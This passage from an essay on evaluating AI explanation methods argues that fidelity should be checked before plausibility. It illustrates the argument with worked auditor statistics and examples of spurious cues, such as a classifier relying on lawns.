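In their VXAI review, Dembinsky and colleagues include plausibility as a criterion but rank fidelity first, because without fidelity an explanation could be arbitrary. Stability comes next, then parsimony and plausibility, with coverage and efficiency as a bonus. They offer this order as general guidance, since different uses may need different weights. They consider fidelity most important for trust, while parsimony is often the most practical concern for making explanations accessible.

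An invented example shows what the order changes. Suppose an auditor has 400 explanations of models known to use accidental cues, and half of the explanations are faithful. As in the third case above, 10% of the faithful explanations and 75% of the unfaithful ones are plausible. A fidelity test passes 90% of the faithful explanations and 20% of the unfaithful ones, regardless of plausibility.

| Result | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share that is faithful |
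|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the fidelity test | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| Passes and is plausible | 18 | 30 | 38% |
| Passes and is implausible | 162 | 10 | 94% |

An auditor who keeps only the explanations that meet both criteria ends up with the same 48 in either order, and most of them are unfaithful. The order matters for the other explanations. Checking plausibility is often quick, but an auditor who does it first and discards the failures would throw away the 162 faithful explanations that reveal the cues before testing them. An auditor who checks fidelity first can keep every explanation that passes and treat the implausible ones as a reason to examine the model.

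Starting with fidelity is only as reliable as the available tests, which can disagree. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend using several complementary metrics. If two tests with the rates above made unrelated mistakes, passing both would raise the probability of fidelity from 50% to 95%. But the tests may make the same mistakes. When an input contains the same information twice, removing either copy may leave the output unchanged. Every test that removes one feature at a time would then underrate both copies.

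The review and Jin and colleagues agree that plausibility cannot replace a fidelity test, but they disagree about whether it should help to choose between explanations that have passed one. There may well be a choice, since Jin and colleagues note that several explanations can be highly faithful and still differ in other ways. Preferring the shorter one is usually reasonable if its errors are no more common or serious. Preferring the more convincing one is riskier, because a bank could then pick the explanation that leaves out the postcode. It seems safer at this stage to record how plausible each explanation is than to use plausibility to choose between them.

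### Implausible explanations of flawed models

Once an explanation has passed a good fidelity test, its plausibility is evidence about the model. For example, if a faithful heatmap looks odd because it marks the lawn, the classifier is relying on the lawn.

By the rates in the first table, a faithful explanation is implausible 20% of the time if the model is sound and 90% of the time if it uses an accidental cue. If the auditor initially considers the two equally likely, one implausible but faithful explanation raises the probability that the model uses a cue from 50% to 82%. If only one model in ten uses such a cue, the probability rises from 10% to 33%, which is enough to justify a closer look but not to reject the model.

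An implausible reason can also be a good one. Jin and colleagues list discovering new knowledge and detecting bias among the uses of implausible explanations for correct predictions. A model might have found a sign of disease that doctors had overlooked. Neither fidelity nor plausibility can distinguish such a discovery from an accidental cue, so someone has to test the model on cases where a real sign and an accidental cue would lead to different results. The dog classifier could be tested on photographs of dogs indoors and of empty lawns, and the medical model on patients from other hospitals, where an accidental cue is less likely to accompany the disease.
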